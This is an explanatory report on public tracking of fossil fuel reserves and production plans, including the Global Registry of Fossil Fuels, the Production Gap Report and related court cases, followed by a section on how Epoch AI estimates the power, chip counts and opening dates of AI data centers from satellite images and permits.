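The model uses a coal mine's depth and type of coal to estimate its methane emissions. It leaves out other emissions from running the mine and methane leaks from abandoned mines. Users can count methane by its warming effect over 100 years, as the Production Gap Report does, or over 20 years, which makes each tonne count roughly three times as much.

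### What the database covers

At its launch, the registry had data on more than 50,000 fields in 89 countries, and Carbon Tracker put its coverage at 75% of world production. Lavery reported in *Open source Global Registry of Fossil Fuels launched* that, measured by emissions, the registry included 93% of coal projects and 87% of gas projects but only 46% of oil projects.

The share for oil had since risen to 68% by July 2026, according to the registry's home page, *Global Registry of Fossil Fuel Reserves and Emissions*. The page counts 46,741 "assets and groups of assets", fewer than the 50,000 fields at the launch, perhaps because it groups some fields together. National totals are more complete, covering 139 countries and 99% of production.

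Most of these numbers had appeared elsewhere. In *Fossil Fuels Registry Promises Global Warming Data. Does It Deliver?*, a review for environmental journalists, Davis (2022) traced the largest share to the US Energy Information Administration. Other figures came from the oil company BP and from OPEC. Davis also found that parts of the website did not work, and advised reporters to start with the US agency's own data for the time being. According to the registry's *About Us* page, it draws on Global Energy Monitor's trackers of coal mines and of oil and gas extraction where no structured public dataset exists.

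In an early set of questions and answers, the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels explains that reserves figures are commercial and geological judgements rather than measurements, and that no verified global source exists. Even the expensive commercial databases fill gaps with what it calls "intelligent guesswork". The registry's builders therefore chose to show where each number comes from and, where possible, to display conflicting figures side by side. The numbers may still be wrong, but users can see the sources, which they often can't do with commercial databases.

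The database's main advance was free access to data on individual projects. Costley (2022), in *The first database tracking fossil fuels just went live*, quotes Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist who was not involved in the work, calling the detail on specific projects "a unique aspect". The largest single source in the database was Saudi Arabia's Ghawar oil field, with about 525 million tonnes of emissions a year.

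Carbon Tracker also compared emissions with the taxes that producers pay. In 2018, Iraq received nearly $100 in tax for each tonne of emissions from its fossil fuels, and the United Kingdom just over $5. The British treasury would therefore lose much less revenue than Iraq's for each tonne of emissions avoided by leaving fuel in the ground.

### Two ratios of seven

Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* for the launch gave the finding that made the news, which was that producing and burning all the world's reserves would release over 3.5 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases, more than seven times the carbon budget for 1.5 °C. The United States and Russia each held enough reserves to use up the whole budget on its own.

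The budget in this comparison was 500 billion tonnes, the amount that remained at the start of 2020 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. By the launch, people had emitted over 100 billion tonnes of that, so the ratio was already about nine. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) puts the remaining budget at 170 billion tonnes, which would raise the ratio above twenty even if reserves had not grown. The comparison overstates the ratio somewhat, because the 3.5 trillion tonnes include methane, which the carbon budget already allows for.

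Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) gives a similar ratio, putting the emissions from existing extraction projects at nearly seven times the remaining budget. Oil Change International is a campaign group whose staff contributed to the white paper. Its ratio uses a much smaller budget than the registry's and counts only developed fields and mines. With a budget of 130 to 170 billion tonnes, it implies roughly 900 to 1,200 billion tonnes of CO2, at most about a third of the registry's total.

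The second ratio is more worrying because companies have already committed money to the wells and mines it covers. Keeping warming to 1.5 °C would therefore mean closing working sites early as well as opening no new ones. IISD's *Existing oil, gas and coal extraction sites need to be closed down* reports that a study in *Environmental Research Letters* reached the same conclusion.

### How it differs from the Production Gap Report

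The registry's headline figure is a total stock of reserves, while the Production Gap Report's is an annual flow. Developed reserves of 900 to 1,200 billion tonnes would last roughly 25 to 30 years at the current rate of fossil emissions, but the total doesn't show whether producers will extract them over 15 years or 50. The Production Gap Report gives a figure for 2030, which a government can compare with its climate target for that year. The registry's figure, however, doesn't depend on the model scenarios that account for much of the uncertainty in the production gap, and a user can compare it directly with a carbon budget.

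The registry also lists individual projects, while the Production Gap Report works with national totals. People can sue over an oil field or vote on it at a shareholder meeting, which they can't do with a national total. Mark Campanale, the founder of Carbon Tracker, told Costley that he wanted civil society groups to use the data to challenge governments when they issue licences. He hoped that investors in companies such as Shell and Exxon would use it to challenge expansion plans.

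The two also use different kinds of evidence. The Production Gap Report relies on governments' stated intentions, while Byrnes wanted evidence of what companies have paid for. The launch figure of 3.5 trillion tonnes lost most of the advantage of such evidence, because it included reserves that no company has committed to extracting. Oil Change International's narrower count therefore suits Byrnes's purpose better.

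The registry and the Production Gap Report are less independent than they look. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, a coordinating lead author of the report, was also on the registry's technical advisory panel.

### What became of the official registry

The idea initially had good prospects. The 2021 Production Gap Report, co-published by UNEP, suggested that governments jointly create an independently managed registry of their production plans and policies. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative quoted the passage in a briefing that year, *A Global Registry of Fossil Fuels*, and promised to persuade governments to report their own data over time.

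The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Endorsements* collects statements from the head of UNEP, ministers from Ireland and Tuvalu, and a German state secretary. They welcome the database and praise transparency, but none promises to send it data. That would have been a small commitment for Ireland or Germany, since neither is a large oil or gas producer, and Tuvalu has no fossil fuel industry to report on.

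In 2023 Carbon Tracker told a UN review of climate progress that UNEP had "agreed to work formally" with it to promote the registry to governments. Carbon Tracker still planned for governments to report and verify the data themselves. It also proposed changes to the tables in which industrialised countries report their emissions to the UN. Countries would give fuel quantities in both mass and energy, so that outsiders could see how they convert between the two. They would also explain their emission factors and state the margins of error, which are now hard to find in reports hundreds of pages long.

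Developing countries would fill in three of the same tables. Only six of them had ever reported emissions from oil production, according to Carbon Tracker, and most of the world's coal, oil and gas production went unreported in the UN process. The proposals would have improved the record of production, but none added a column for reserves. Even if countries had accepted them all, the UN would have had much less information than Byrnes wanted.

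Four years after the launch, no government appears to report to the registry. The Paris Agreement still does not require countries to declare their reserves or production. In July 2026 the registry's home page listed Carbon Tracker, Global Energy Monitor and two charitable foundations as the organisations behind the database, but not UNEP. UNEP has also dropped out of the Production Gap Report, so neither project now has a UN body as a partner or publisher.

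The database looks close to abandoned, which makes it a poor source for 2026 figures. Its main downloadable model still contains the production and reserves data "published at launch", according to Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Data Sets and Downloads*, and its estimates of emissions from oil and gas extraction are based on IEA data published in 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels*, an automated record of open-source software, shows that programmers last changed the website's code in December 2022. Carbon Tracker could have updated the data without changing the code, and the higher coverage of oil suggests that someone did so at least once. But Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Research and Analysis* describes "an extensive library" of studies using the data and appears to list none.

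From the start, governments had little incentive to take part. A government that reported its reserves would have given campaigners an official figure to use against it. It would have learned little in return, because it already knew its own reserves and could buy estimates of other countries' reserves.

### A neutral tool from a campaign

Carbon Tracker describes the registry as "entirely policy neutral". The early questions and answers also say that it is neither for nor against any particular policy, but a few lines earlier they call it an initiative of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty campaign. The treaty initiative commissioned the prototype and paid for the first stage of the work. The current *About Us* page credits only the foundations that funded the registry later.

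The claim holds up fairly well for the data. The reserves figures come from governments, companies and statistical agencies, some of which have an interest in selling oil, and Carbon Tracker published its model and sources for anyone to check. JPT's *Global Registry of Fossil Fuels Launched*, an article in a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes the emission factors without disputing them. It does question whether the registry's purpose is the best approach when forecasters expect the world to need oil and gas until at least 2050, and it warns that withdrawing finance from producers could have side effects.

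The framing is less neutral, because comparing reserves with the 1.5 °C budget assumes that the budget should decide how much countries extract. That assumption is defensible, since most governments have signed up to the temperature goal, but it is still a policy position. *Global registry of fossil fuels* (2023), a short review for students and librarians, recommends the database and advises readers to consider Carbon Tracker's motives for creating it.

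The registry's origin probably mattered more to governments than to researchers, who can check the numbers regardless of who paid for them. Oil-exporting governments would have had to join a project whose founders wanted the registry to support a treaty against those countries' main industry. A UN host might have eased their suspicion, but governments would first have had to agree to one.

### Catching decisions earlier

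Reserves appear late in a project. A government first issues an exploration licence, a company may then find oil or gas, and the company decides whether to invest only after that. Opponents have a better chance of stopping a project before the company invests, so other trackers follow the earlier steps.

Global Energy Monitor's oil and gas extraction tracker follows new discoveries and projects that companies have recently approved. The Daily Climate's *New oil and gas projects pose a threat to climate goals* summarises an earlier report that used the tracker to show a sharp increase in such projects, led by the United States. The tracker no longer supplies data to the registry, but it still operates, and users can look up a particular field in it directly. A companion tracker for coal mines lists each mine's output, depth and type of coal.

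IISD, one of the Production Gap Report's publishers, tracks an earlier stage, the award of exploration licences, in its monthly newsletter, the Carbon Minefields Oil and Gas Exploration Monitor. According to the May 2026 edition, the United States awarded 74 new licences in April, more than any other country for the second month in a row. Burning all the oil and gas in the licensed areas could release 35.5 million tonnes of CO2, about what the world emits from fossil fuels in eight hours. Exploration often finds nothing, so the true figure could be much lower.

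A licence therefore gives early warning of a small and uncertain amount of CO2, while the amount from a developed field is large, fairly certain and much harder to stop. IISD focuses on expansion because existing fields already hold more than enough oil and gas to meet demand if the world keeps to the Paris limits. IISD's *August 2026* (2026) cites research in *Science* for this.

The newsletter takes its figures from Rystad Energy, a commercial data company. IISD's staff use AI and other software to extract and analyse the data, then review the results. The monthly totals are free to read, but checking them against the underlying records requires access to Rystad's data, the kind of paid service that Byrnes had hoped a public registry would make unnecessary.

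## Has tracking changed how much fossil fuel is produced?

Governments plan to produce more fossil fuel now than when the tracking began. Planned production stayed about 110% above the level consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C until 2023, then rose to 120% above it in 2025. All 20 countries in the latest Production Gap Report still give producers substantial financial and policy support, and the cost to public budgets is close to the record.

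Byrnes, one of the people who proposed the registry, conceded in the 2020 white paper that transparency would not end fossil fuel production by itself, and presented it as one of several measures for holding governments to account. Publication might embarrass governments whose plans contradict their promises, give opponents evidence to use in court, warn investors that they are paying for fuel nobody will buy, and give negotiators figures they can agree on. The best-documented effects are in court, and even there the trackers played a small part.

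### Why the totals cannot settle it

The gap might have widened more without tracking, so a wider gap doesn't prove that tracking failed. Between 2019 and 2025, a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and two changes of US president affected production plans. The effect of a report that comes out every two years would be hard to detect alongside theirs.

Figures for single fuels can mislead in the other direction, by making governments' plans look more restrained than they are. In 2019, governments planned to produce 59% more oil in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C, according to Down To Earth (2019), an Indian environmental magazine. By 2025 the excess had fallen to 31%. The analysts switched to a new set of climate scenarios in 2023, which probably explains much of the fall. Governments still plan for oil production to rise until 2050.

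A better test would compare countries. The Production Gap Report has added countries over the years, so a researcher could check whether a country's plans grew more slowly after it was added. But the analysts chose countries for their production levels, available data and clear climate targets, according to Inside Climate News. A government with a clear climate target might have restrained production anyway.

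### The Surrey oil wells

The clearest case of a court using the Production Gap Report is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024; *Finch*). Surrey County Council had allowed a developer to keep two oil wells and drill four more. Sarah Finch, acting for a local campaign group, argued that the permission was unlawful because the project's environmental impact assessment covered only emissions at the site and left out the CO2 from burning the oil. The court agreed with her by three votes to two.

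The law requires the authority to assess the damage a project would do, and let the public see the assessment, before it decides whether to approve the project, but it does not forbid harmful projects. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) opens with a line from Lord Leggatt's majority judgment: "You can only care about what you know about". Tromans and Keating had acted in the case for the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog.

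Lord Leggatt cited the Production Gap Report twice in his opening paragraphs. He cited the 2023 edition for the fact that close to 90% of CO2 emissions come from fossil fuels. He cited the 2019 edition to answer the objection that other producers would replace any oil left in the ground, which is known as leakage. According to that edition, each barrel left in the ground in one region eventually reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. Other producers would therefore replace only 40% to 80% of it, so leaving it in the ground would still reduce emissions.

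Lord Leggatt did not use the production gap itself, and his conclusion probably did not depend on the leakage estimate either. All sides agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, that the emissions were easy to calculate and that they would have a significant effect on the climate. They disagreed only about whether those emissions counted in law as effects of the project. Lord Leggatt thought they plainly did, and offered the leakage estimate as an additional point.

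Critics give the report a bigger role. In *The Supreme Court's curious source*, an opinion piece for Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against net-zero policies, Bruno Prior calls the Production Gap Reports "a key source for the majority decision". He objects that the leakage estimate rests on a single study, whose lead author, Peter Erickson, also co-wrote the 2019 report. (Byrnes also thanks Erickson, among others, for help with the registry white paper.) Prior adds that some economics professors find the matter less clear-cut, and that politicians should choose whether to limit supply or demand.

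Prior is right that judges should check an estimate when its author is citing his own work, but he overstates how much depended on the estimate. The ruling did not limit supply, since the council could still approve the wells once it had considered the emissions.

He also concedes that it was reasonable for the judges to treat a UN publication as authoritative. Lord Leggatt attributed both editions to UNEP. UNEP did not publish the 2025 edition, so a lawyer who cites it will have to rely on the reputation of three research institutes.

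### From a court victory to a working gas field

*Finch* soon affected much larger projects. *Jackdaw and Rosebank* (Hamid, 2026), written for Greenpeace UK, recounts that Britain's Conservative government had approved two North Sea fields, Jackdaw in June 2022 and Rosebank in September 2023, and that Greenpeace challenged both approvals. A court then overturned the approvals because the assessments had left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas, according to ESG Today's *Court Ruling Halts UK Approval of Major Shell, Equinor Oil and Gas Projects*. The companies had to assess those emissions and apply again.

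On 21 October 2026, the government approved Jackdaw for a second time. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Jackdaw gas field gets green light* (2026) says that the minister considered the emissions from burning the gas, as *Finch* requires, and concluded that the field would not stop the UK meeting its legal limits on emissions. The department expects Jackdaw to raise domestic gas production by about 6% at its peak. It also argued that the field would reduce imports of fuels with higher emissions, at a time when events in the Middle East had pushed up energy bills.

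The lawsuit seems to have delayed Shell, the field's developer, only a little. When the court overturned the approval in January 2025, Shell expected to start production the following year. In October 2026 the government said gas could flow by the end of that month, so Shell must have done nearly all the construction while the field had no valid approval. As Byrnes argued, a project is much harder to stop once a company has spent the money.

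EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026) reports that, as of 22 October, the government had not decided whether to approve Rosebank. If it refuses, *Finch* will have helped to stop a field with more than 300 million barrels of oil and gas. By the registry's emission factors for oil, burning that much would release roughly 100 to 120 million tonnes of CO2, about what the world emits from fossil fuels in a day. After leakage at the rate Lord Leggatt cited, the net reduction would equal about 5 to 17 hours of world emissions.

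No one could detect a saving of that size in the production gap. The excess that governments plan for 2030 alone, about 25 billion tonnes, equals the lifetime emissions of more than 200 fields like Rosebank. Lawsuits against new projects could not close the gap even if campaigners won them all. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative told the UN in 2023 that without any expansion, emissions in 2030 would still be 66% above the level that gives a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C.

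Campaigners have also sued at an earlier stage, before companies spend much money. OE Digital's *UK Court Dismisses Oil License Challenge* reports that the conservation group Oceana lost a challenge to a set of British exploration licences. Oceana's lawyers called the licences "a clear pathway towards extracting oil and gas". The energy department had stopped defending similar cases after *Finch*, but it defended this one, arguing that the licences allow only early exploration and that further assessments would follow before any production. Trackers of exploration licences therefore give campaigners early warning of possible production, but campaigners may not yet be able to use that warning in court.

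Information about emissions changed decisions in these cases because a law required the authority to consider the emissions before approving a particular site, and opponents could go to court if it didn't. A published world total creates no such duty. The trackers weren't needed as a source of data either, since the developer must now calculate and publish a project's emissions.

But the law contains no limit on production, so a minister can consider the emissions and approve the field anyway. The limits that the energy secretary applied to Jackdaw cover emissions within the UK, so if British gas replaces imported gas, burning it doesn't bring the UK closer to exceeding them. Campaigners who want courts to block fields, not just delay them, would need a legal limit on extraction.

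### International courts and climate talks

During hearings for the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, Judge Sarah Cleveland asked what specific obligations countries that produce fossil fuels have under international law. Several major producers answered that they have none, according to van Asselt and Rao, two climate lawyers at Cambridge. Small island states and other vulnerable countries replied that such obligations exist and that some states have already breached them. A number of European and Latin American governments accepted the need to move away from fossil fuels but wanted each country to choose its own path and timetable.

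The court rejected the producers' position and held that states' climate obligations cover production as well as consumption, and that environmental assessments must account for emissions further down the supply chain, much as *Finch* had required in Britain. Within weeks, South African environmental groups cited that finding in a challenge to offshore drilling permits.

The production gap seems to have come up at the ICJ too. Judges Cleveland and Dalveer Bhandari wrote in a joint declaration that fossil fuel production was "on a collision course" with climate science. Foster, in *Implications for continued fossil fuel exploration, exploitation, export and consumption*, notes that they also said states intend to produce in 2030 more than double the amount consistent with 1.5 °C. That figure matches the Production Gap Report's headline and probably comes from it. The judges used it to argue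 for a firmer line on fossil fuels than the full court took in its opinion, which is itself only advisory.

In the UN climate talks, the link between tracking and results is weaker. The treaty initiative cited the 2021 production gap in its submission to the first global stocktake, the UN's review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake ended at COP28 with the agreement to transition away from fossil fuels. The submission probably deserves little credit for that, since the UN had invited comments from any observer organisation and many governments wanted such a phrase for their own reasons. The initiative had also asked governments to agree to mandatory reporting to the registry, but they did not.

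Supporters of the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels hoped that shared data would help governments trust one another. Patrick Graichen, then a German state secretary, endorsed the registry, calling transparency "key to building trust in international climate cooperation". That may be true, but nobody has tested it for fossil fuels, because no government appears to report to the registry.

Success in court may make the UN climate talks harder. Before the COP30 conference of November 2025, van Asselt and Rao expected governments to resist language on fossil fuels more strongly after the ICJ's opinion, because they might fear that courts would use any new UN decision to interpret the climate treaties.

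### What governments did at home

Some governments limited production without help from the trackers. Byrnes reports that by September 2020, Spain, Belize, Costa Rica, France, New Zealand and Ireland had adopted or announced limits on new fossil fuel projects. The first Production Gap Report was then less than a year old, and the registry did not yet exist. The UK, which the report has covered for several editions, now refuses to license exploration of new fields. The government describes this as a manifesto promise, and no public evidence connects the promise to the report.

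The best evidence that tracking has influenced national plans is that Brazil and Colombia joined the four countries already modelling production in line with net zero between the 2023 and 2025 editions. The analysts have long asked governments to align production plans with climate goals, so the report may have helped. But the COP28 agreement, reached in the same two years, could explain the change just as well. Over the same period, 11 of the 20 countries raised their near-term production plans for at least one fuel.

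The tracking may have had more influence through the treaty campaign. In 2019, a Down To Earth article expressed hope that the first Production Gap Report would be "the catalyst" for a non-proliferation approach to fossil fuels. When the treaty initiative wrote to the UN in March 2023, only two countries, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, had called for a treaty. Thirty are now developing one. The campaign relies on the production gap to explain why a treaty is necessary, and making that case would be harder without a figure. The public record doesn't show whether the figure persuaded any of those governments.

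### Investors

The 2019 report warned that a gap of this size "implies a risk of substantial over-investment" in fossil fuels. If governments keep their climate promises, demand will fall and some new fields and mines will never repay their cost. Byrnes hoped that a registry of government-verified reserves would help investors judge which ones those would be.

There seems to be no documented case of an investor abandoning a project because of either tracker, and such cases are probably rare. Large investors can buy more detailed data from commercial providers, so they learn little from a free database. Investors who believe the government plans described in the Production Gap Report also have reason to doubt its warning and little reason to sell, because the plans show that governments do not intend to keep production within their climate pledges. By 2050, planned production is 141% above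 the level those pledges imply.

Public support for producers weakens the warning further, because taxpayers carry part of the risk that the report describes. Companies record subsidies in their accounts but not climate targets, even when a minister announces both in the same year.

### How producers answered

Publishing production plans can embarrass a government only if it minds being criticised for them. Christiana Figueres, the former head of the UN climate secretariat, called the Production Gap Report "a mirror held up to the world" in her foreword to the 2025 edition, which describes the United States as "the starkest case of a country recommitting to fossil fuels". Asked for a response, White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers told Inside Climate News that President Trump had "ended Joe Biden's war on American energy" and would restore the country's energy dominance. The published response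 did not dispute the figures. The administration was proud of the growth that the report criticised, so publishing the figures put no pressure on it.

The British government cares more about its climate reputation, but it also defended new production. When it approved Jackdaw, it described its approach to the North Sea as pragmatic and said the UK would need oil and gas for decades even on its way to net zero. It also set up an Energy Wealth Fund, starting with £2 billion, to invest North Sea tax revenues in low-carbon energy. Almost every producer can make a similar argument for its own fields, so national plans that each look reasonable add up to more than double the production consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Campaigners can do little to rebut these arguments with the headline figure, because it does not show whose production should fall.

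A government that dislikes such figures can also stop collecting the data. Drugmand reports that by September 2025, the Trump administration had removed earlier climate reports from official websites and moved to end the rule that makes large polluters report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Production Gap Report relies on the same government's Energy Information Administration for its US figures. If that agency stopped publishing its outlook, the analysts would have to piece together the plans of the United States, the world's largest oil and gas producer, from company documents, as they already do for Saudi oil.

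## What can the public learn about planned AI data centers?

Companies have no general duty to publish their plans for AI data centers, so outsiders have to work them out from construction sites, permits and statements to investors. The most detailed free source is a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Once construction has begun, the database gives good estimates of a site's eventual size and rougher estimates of its opening date. It contains much less about projects that aren't yet under construction, and it often can't show who will use the chips.

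### From a news story to a number of chips

Analysts usually hear of a new site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They sometimes find one by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

If they know only the town or county, they search satellite images for large areas of cleared land. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by the cooling equipment on its roof or around its walls, its rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

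Permits contain details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center's builder normally needs an air quality permit. The application lists the number and power of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

The analysts then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, floor space, and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in the permit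 implies almost the same capacity.

Two formulas turn cooling into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

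The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know which chips a data center uses, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. They assume a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities.

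The cooling estimate could in theory be too high or too low by a factor of two, because the same unit can run at different settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. More cautiously, it estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 500 MW would then probably have between about 360 and 700 MW.

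Misidentifying the type of cooling causes bigger errors. The analysts first took the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, so the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too high for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

The data center at Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centers for OpenAI. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power, including the substations, the cooling equipment and direct company reports. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Of this, 103 MW is IT power, a figure Crusoe had reported.

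Crusoe also disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Each chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so each building has the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each building costs $3.9 billion. Together, the eight buildings have 824 MW of IT power and the equivalent of just over a million H100s, and they cost $31.2 billion.

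The opening dates needed more guesswork. Builders began clearing land on 31 May 2024. The table, based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), shows when Epoch thinks each building began operating and the reasons for each estimate.

| Building | Estimated start | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, and a satellite image showed a finished building with neatly parked cars |
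| 2 | 24 December 2025 | A Texas building filing gave this completion date, and images fitted it |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Both looked finished in March, but Oracle implied on 22 April that only two buildings were running, so the analysts allowed another month |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | The analysts extrapolated from the progress of Building 3 |

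Epoch AI lists the whole site as operational, but the last quarter of its capacity is based on an extrapolation from Building 3 to Building 8. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. The analysts assumed that Building 3 had started operating seven months after that, in April, so they estimated that Building 8 would start in October. They now estimate that Building 3 started in late May, which would move Building 8's start to late November.

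The revised date for Buildings 3 and 4 may also be too early. Crusoe had planned to finish them in March 2026, according to building permits cited in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview also cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June. An image can show that a building is finished, but the chips may start running weeks or months later.

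### What the database covers

At launch, the hub covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the hub included 46% of the world's working AI capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

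Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Others are in China and Malaysia. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the coverage more balanced. Anyone can download the data for free, and some other public trackers rely on it. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, for example, lists the hub as the baseline for a tracker of data centers and the government approvals for them.

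The ranking of the largest sites changes within weeks. In early November, Amazon's New Carlisle, Indiana, site for the AI company Anthropic had the most power. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis from 946 to 1,246 MW, putting it ahead of New Carlisle, which has 1,037 MW. Abilene is third, followed by Meta's Prometheus with 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta with 636 MW.

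The largest planned sites would each use more power than any site does now. In November, Epoch AI (2026) projected that by 2028 Fairwater in Wisconsin would have 2,263 MW of IT power, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, a Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 1,632 MW.

Epoch AI's data center hub includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. In practice, this limits the projections to the next two or three years. The hub also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of AI capacity.

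### How well the projections have held up

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. It expected New Carlisle to do so in January, but Cleanview's satellite analysis put the date in March. Abilene was due in July and, by Epoch AI's current estimate, passed 1 GW in November. Prometheus was due in May but still has only about 0.8 GW, including the usual allowance for cooling. The analysts expected Fairwater in Wisconsin to be complete in September 2027, but it is now expected in the second quarter of 2028.

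The projection for Colossus 2 was more accurate. Epoch AI expected it to be the most powerful site of 2026, with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, and now estimates 1.475 million. So the early projections predicted fairly well which sites would be largest but were mostly too optimistic about dates, typically by a few months. This is a limited test because, for several sites, it compares Epoch AI's projections with its own later estimates.

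Epoch AI often revises its capacity estimates. Its *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes, contained 404 entries in early November 2026. The entries include new sites and newly opened buildings as well as corrections, so the total isn't an error rate. Some corrections are large. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. The same day, it named Meta as the likely owner of the chips and changed the mix of chips it expected there.

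Estimates of power seem to be much more stable than estimates of computing capacity. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because its analysts had changed their minds about which chips were inside. They lowered their estimate of the site's power only from 199 to 197 MW. In April, they expected a planned Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) gives 3.6 million. The planned IT power was 1,400 MW both times.

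Other corrections come from people with inside knowledge, who can catch mistakes that satellite images would not reveal. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert told the analysts in April 2026 that six buildings they had counted at Prometheus either were not for AI or did not hold the chips they had assumed. Removing them lowered the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

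### Checking announcements from space

Company announcements can be wrong by much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete.

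An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, which would have left 18 days for the work. In late August, part of the main building still had no steel. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its timetable had also slipped. By then it was promising only a first phase, for December 2026.

Imagery can also reveal permit breaches. Local authorities in Memphis had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to the owner of Colossus, the older neighbour of Colossus 2. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints from residents, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

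This assessment was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so it is not fully independent, but it openly describes the limits of satellite images. The images show the outside of a building, not the chips, and clouds can hide a site for long periods. Analysts can count fans but can't see how fast they turn. For Colossus, the cooling method gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is a lot for a local group but little for a foundation or a government.

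The Federation of American Scientists also says satellites are much better at monitoring known sites than at finding unknown ones. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi, for example, started with a newspaper report. A public tracker therefore depends on someone first talking about a site, filing a permit for it or publishing a story about it.

### What paying customers can see

SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells a model that covers about 5,000 data centers, roughly 50 times as many as Epoch AI covers. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the model draws on property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, which software checks for changes. 451 Research's commercial database lists over 13,000 facilities in 130 countries, according to Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*.

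Many of those facilities have little to do with AI, so the extra coverage is less useful than it looks. Still, buyers of the data can see thousands of smaller sites that the public can't. Campaigners against oil and gas have the same problem with Rystad Energy's commercial data.

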